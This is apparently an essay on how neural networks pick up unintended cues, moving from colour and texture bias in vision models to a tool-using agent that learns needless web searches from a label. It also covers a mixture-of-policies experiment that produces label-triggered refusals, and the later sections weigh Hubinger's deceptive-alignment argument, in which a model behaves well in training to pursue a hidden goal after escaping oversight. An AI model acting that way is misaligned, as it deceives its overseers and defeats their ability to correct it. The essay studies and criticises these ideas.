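The study that best fits Cotra's claim is about colour, not the texture bias found in Tübingen. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on sets in which two of these cues always changed together, so either cue was enough to predict every label. They then froze each network and tested how well a linear classifier could recover each cue from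 its upper layers.

When colour and shape went together, the classifier recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was even harder to recover than before training. When shape and texture went together, the classifier recovered shape better than texture. The networks thus favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The classifier's accuracy at recovering the cues from networks with random weights followed the same order.

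The second half of that ranking doesn't contradict the Tübingen result, because Hermann and Lampinen measured what a network represents rather than which cue determines its answer.

Cotra writes that nobody really knows why colour is easier. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) offers the plausible explanation that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel but has to relate many pixels to one another to identify a shape.

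Her claim that networks "usually" go by colour is too broad, though. Scimeca and colleagues' networks did so almost every time, but the ImageNet-trained network that Ritter and colleagues tested matched new objects by shape. Tartaglini and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Feinman and Lake in which simple networks learned a shape bias from very few examples. Colour is a poor guide to most ImageNet classes (a car can be almost any colour), so Ritter's network had probably learned in training to give it little weight. Language models are likewise trained at length on text before anyone trains them to act, and the cues they then learn easily may be quite different from those an untrained network learns easily.

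### Random crops and larger models

Hubinger (2022) used a similar example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk to alignment researchers. He said that if a network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and someone then swaps the colours, the network always classifies by colour.

A commenter on the transcript blamed the training data, particularly random crops, rather than the architecture, and said that networks reliably learn to use shape when the crops are more natural. Hubinger answered that data and inductive bias can't be ranked this way, because what a network learns always depends on both. He added that people and networks probably share a bias towards simple rules, which helps both generalise but doesn't ensure that a network learns the rule its designers want.

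The commenter was partly right about texture. Centre crops raised shape bias in the 2019 experiments, but the networks still mostly followed texture. However, Hubinger's example concerned colour, and cropping doesn't explain a preference for colour. Hermann and Lampinen didn't crop their images, and their networks still favoured colour over shape.

If the way engineers crop training images causes part of the texture bias, the bias is less mysterious and easier to correct. But it may not be easier to foresee, because an engineer who adds random crops to improve accuracy has no particular reason to think about texture.

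Another reply is that the problem shrank as models got larger. ViT-22B and several image generators classify by shape nearly as often as people do, so larger models might come to share human preferences without special effort. The counterargument is that vision researchers had a benchmark to aim at and already knew the intended answer. Nearly everyone agrees that the cat with elephant skin is a cat, but nobody has a comparable set of answers for a model whose work people can't check.

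The rejoinder doesn't explain ViT-22B's score very well, since that model's developers trained it as an ordinary classifier. The rejoinder is more convincing about how to interpret such scores. The test of CLIP on blurred images showed that researchers who know the intended answer could still mistake a change in the detail reaching a model for a change in what the model had learned.

### A label that triggers a web search

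Experiments on language-model agents provide more direct evidence than an analogy with vision. In September 2026, *Spurious Tool Use* reported on an agent built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, that could search the web or run Python code. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 maths problems, where code helps, and rewarded only correct final answers. In each training run, they attached one cue, such as a label resembling a web-index reference, to every factual question but no maths problem. The agent could learn when to search from either the question itself or the cue.

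To find out which it had learned, they gave it maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it made a search call, which these problems don't need.

| Cue on factual questions in training | School maths, with / without cue | Harder maths, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 40.1% / 0.9% | 22.6% / 2.7% |
| "Reference" tag | 21.3% / 1.2% | 9.5% / 1.8% |
| Instruction about answer format | 9.5% / 0.0% | 23.4% / 1.7% |
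| None (tested with web-index label) | 1.5% / 0.1% | 2.1% / 2.4% |
| Web-index label, plus a penalty for needless calls | 0.2% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. Accuracy on the same school problems barely changed, at 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, since an agent can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. A test that checked only the answers would probably have missed this shortcut.

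The shortcut appeared only for search, the tool the agent had learned to use well. During training, the agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Adding cues that resembled computer code to maths problems produced no comparable rise in needless Python calls. When the researchers swapped the two kinds of cue, search-like cues on maths problems still had no clear effect on Python calls, and code-like cues on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. They concluded that competence with a tool makes the shortcut possible, and that the shortcut is stronger when the cue's meaning matches the tool.

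If competence makes shortcuts possible, better agents could be more prone to them. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it compared a tool the agent had mastered with one it hadn't, and did not track whether the agent relied on the shortcut more as its skill grew. Search and Python differ in other ways, and the researchers trained only one small model, once per condition. The label's meaning also had an effect. The model probably connected the web-index label with searching because of text it had read, whereas an untrained vision network finds colour easy because of how images are fed into it.

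The penalty in the last row came from another language model, GPT-5 Nano, which judged whether each tool call was necessary. The penalty removed the shortcut without reducing accuracy. But the researchers knew which decision to check, an advantage vision researchers also had with shape, and a judge can easily tell that a school maths problem doesn't need a web search.

### Two behaviours in one model

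Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately produced a more extreme failure. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate two scripted characters equally often. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The same questions appear under both labels. The model begins each response with a character's name, so the researchers could count how often it followed each script.

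They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training had made the model follow Alice's script almost every time, including her refusals. It could still answer the questions, so it hadn't lost the capability.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture of behaviours $\pi_i$ with weights $w_i$. Each weight depends on an adjustable number $\eta_i$, and training to increase the average reward changes that number at the rate

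$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

Here $r_i$ is the average reward of behaviour *i* on the training tasks and $\bar{r}$ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose two behaviours always earn a reward of 1 and start with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, while a third has a weight of 0.6 and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.4, so the first weight rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the second at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Training widens the first behaviour's lead even though both earn the same reward, just as a network may come to rely on colour when shape would give the same accuracy.

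In a further experiment, the researchers labelled the questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and used characters who answer questions up to a certain year and refuse later ones. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy on each of those years in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. Regularly retraining a model on recent tasks may therefore fail to fix its behaviour on future ones. The researchers had put all these behaviours into the model themselves, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how often they arise in ordinary training.

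### From an unintended rule to a hidden goal

As in vision, a language model's training data may fit several rules without determining which one the model learns, and ordinary tests may not reveal which one it learned. The needless searches illustrate both problems. Nothing in them suggests that the agent was planning to mislead anyone. The threat of deceptive models motivated Barzdukas and colleagues' construction, but they state that it doesn't assume planning or intent.

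Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the first lesson more cautiously than Cotra does. They define a model as planning towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured outcome. They take no firm position on how much the networks of the time did this, but expect it to become more common. They describe three routes to an unwanted goal: flawed rewards, fixation on the feedback mechanism itself, and chance correlations between reward and something else in the environment. Training on more varied tasks should remove many of these correlations, but some could remain, such as the one between reward and acquiring resources, which is useful in a wide range of tasks.

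As a rule of thumb, Ngo and colleagues expect models to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, other things being equal. The vision experiments suggest that other things often aren't equal, because networks sometimes used an easy cue instead of a more reliable one.

Hubinger's argument goes much further and concerns what he calls deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so helps it pursue a different goal later. He set aside failures like the one in CoinRun, which designers can correct by moving the coin, and considered only models that fully understand what their trainers want. An aligned model and a deceptive one would then behave identically in training, so inductive bias would determine which one training produced, just as it determines whether a network relies on colour or shape when both fit the training data. Hubinger expected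 it to favour deception, because almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well during training, whereas an aligned model needs exactly the right goal, or an accurate pointer to it.

The colour experiments can't support this last step. They tested which of two visible properties a network picks up, and showing it a blue thneeb is enough to find out. They did not compare the simplicity of honest and deceptive goals, which Hubinger's conclusion depends on. Robert Kirk questioned that comparison in a comment under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, arguing that, to do well in training, a deceptive model also has to represent what its trainers want. An aligned model could use the same representation as its goal, so it need not be more complex than the deceptive one.

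A proxy goal alone doesn't give a model a reason to deceive, either. Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that the model would also have to know that it is in training and value what it could achieve after escaping oversight more than everything it could achieve before. Because training takes so long, this would require a very long-term goal from early on. Neither a preference for colour nor a search triggered by a label is evidence of such a goal.

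In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, Hubinger was positive about the alignment of the models then in use but very worried about future ones. He thought alignment would be comparatively easy if people could detect every problem in a model's behaviour and train it away. Texture bias and the needless searches are both problems of this kind, provided someone thinks to test for them.
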